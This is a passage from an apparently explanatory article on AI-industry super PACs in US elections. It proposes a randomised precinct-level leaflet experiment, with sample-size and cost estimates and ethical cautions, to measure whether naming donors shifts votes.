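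Polls that name a donor give respondents information most voters don't have. In April, nine in ten voters had never heard of Leading the Future. A drop in support in such a poll shows what might happen if an opponent spent enough to tell every voter about the donor. A better survey would first ask people in the district, without prompting, which groups were advertising there.

Opposition to data centres will probably also keep making news. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities. A further rise in opposition would matter to developers and county boards, but it would be weak evidence of a backlash against campaign donors.

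### A study that would settle most

Researchers could test a super PAC's ads by randomising where they run, as Alan Gerber's team did with political ads in 18 Texas media markets in 2006. That team measured the effect with polls, and measuring it in votes would take far more markets. A 1,000-airing lead in a House race is worth about 0.85 points. Even if researchers could predict each market's result to within 2 points, detecting that effect reliably would take about 87 markets with the ads and 87 without, out of only 210 in the country.

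Leaflets can go to much smaller areas, so an experiment on donor disclosure is more practical. Votes are secret, but officials publish results by precinct, and researchers can randomise whole precincts, as Coppock, Green and Porter did with Facebook ads in Florida. They would pick 2028 House primaries in which only one candidate had AI money, because party loyalty can't protect her there, and divide the precincts into three groups:

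- One would get no leaflet.
- Another would get a leaflet describing her position on AI regulation.
- The last would get the same leaflet with one more sentence, naming the real donors behind her ads and how much they gave.

The difference between the second and third groups would be the effect of the donors, separate from the effect of the policy.

A one-point effect on vote share is a sensible size to look for. A candidate with half the vote would lose one point if a third of her supporters read the leaflet, 60 percent of those readers disliked the donors, and 10 percent of that group switched. Suppose that results in similar precincts differ by about 6 points after allowing for past votes. An 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point effect would then require about 560 precincts per group, or about 1,700 in all, which is six primaries if each district has 300 precincts. The study would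 need around 250,000 leaflets. At $1 each, they would cost a little over a quarter of what the AI super PACs spent on an average seat outside the New York primary.

The researchers would have to be careful not to change the result of an election. In 2014 political scientists from Stanford and Dartmouth mailed about 100,000 Montana voters a guide to the ideology of judicial candidates, and the two universities later apologised. A disclosure study should clear its leaflets with election officials and include some candidates backed by each AI network. It should also avoid primaries that look close, where a shift of one point could change the result.

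The result would change a forecast much more than any row in the table. A forecaster might see a 30 percent chance that naming the donors makes a candidate lose a point, and otherwise expect no effect. A study of this size would find a significant loss 80 percent of the time if the effect were real and about 2.5 percent of the time if it weren't, a ratio of 32. A significant loss would therefore raise the forecaster's probability from 30 percent to 93 percent, while the absence of one would lower it to about 8 percent.
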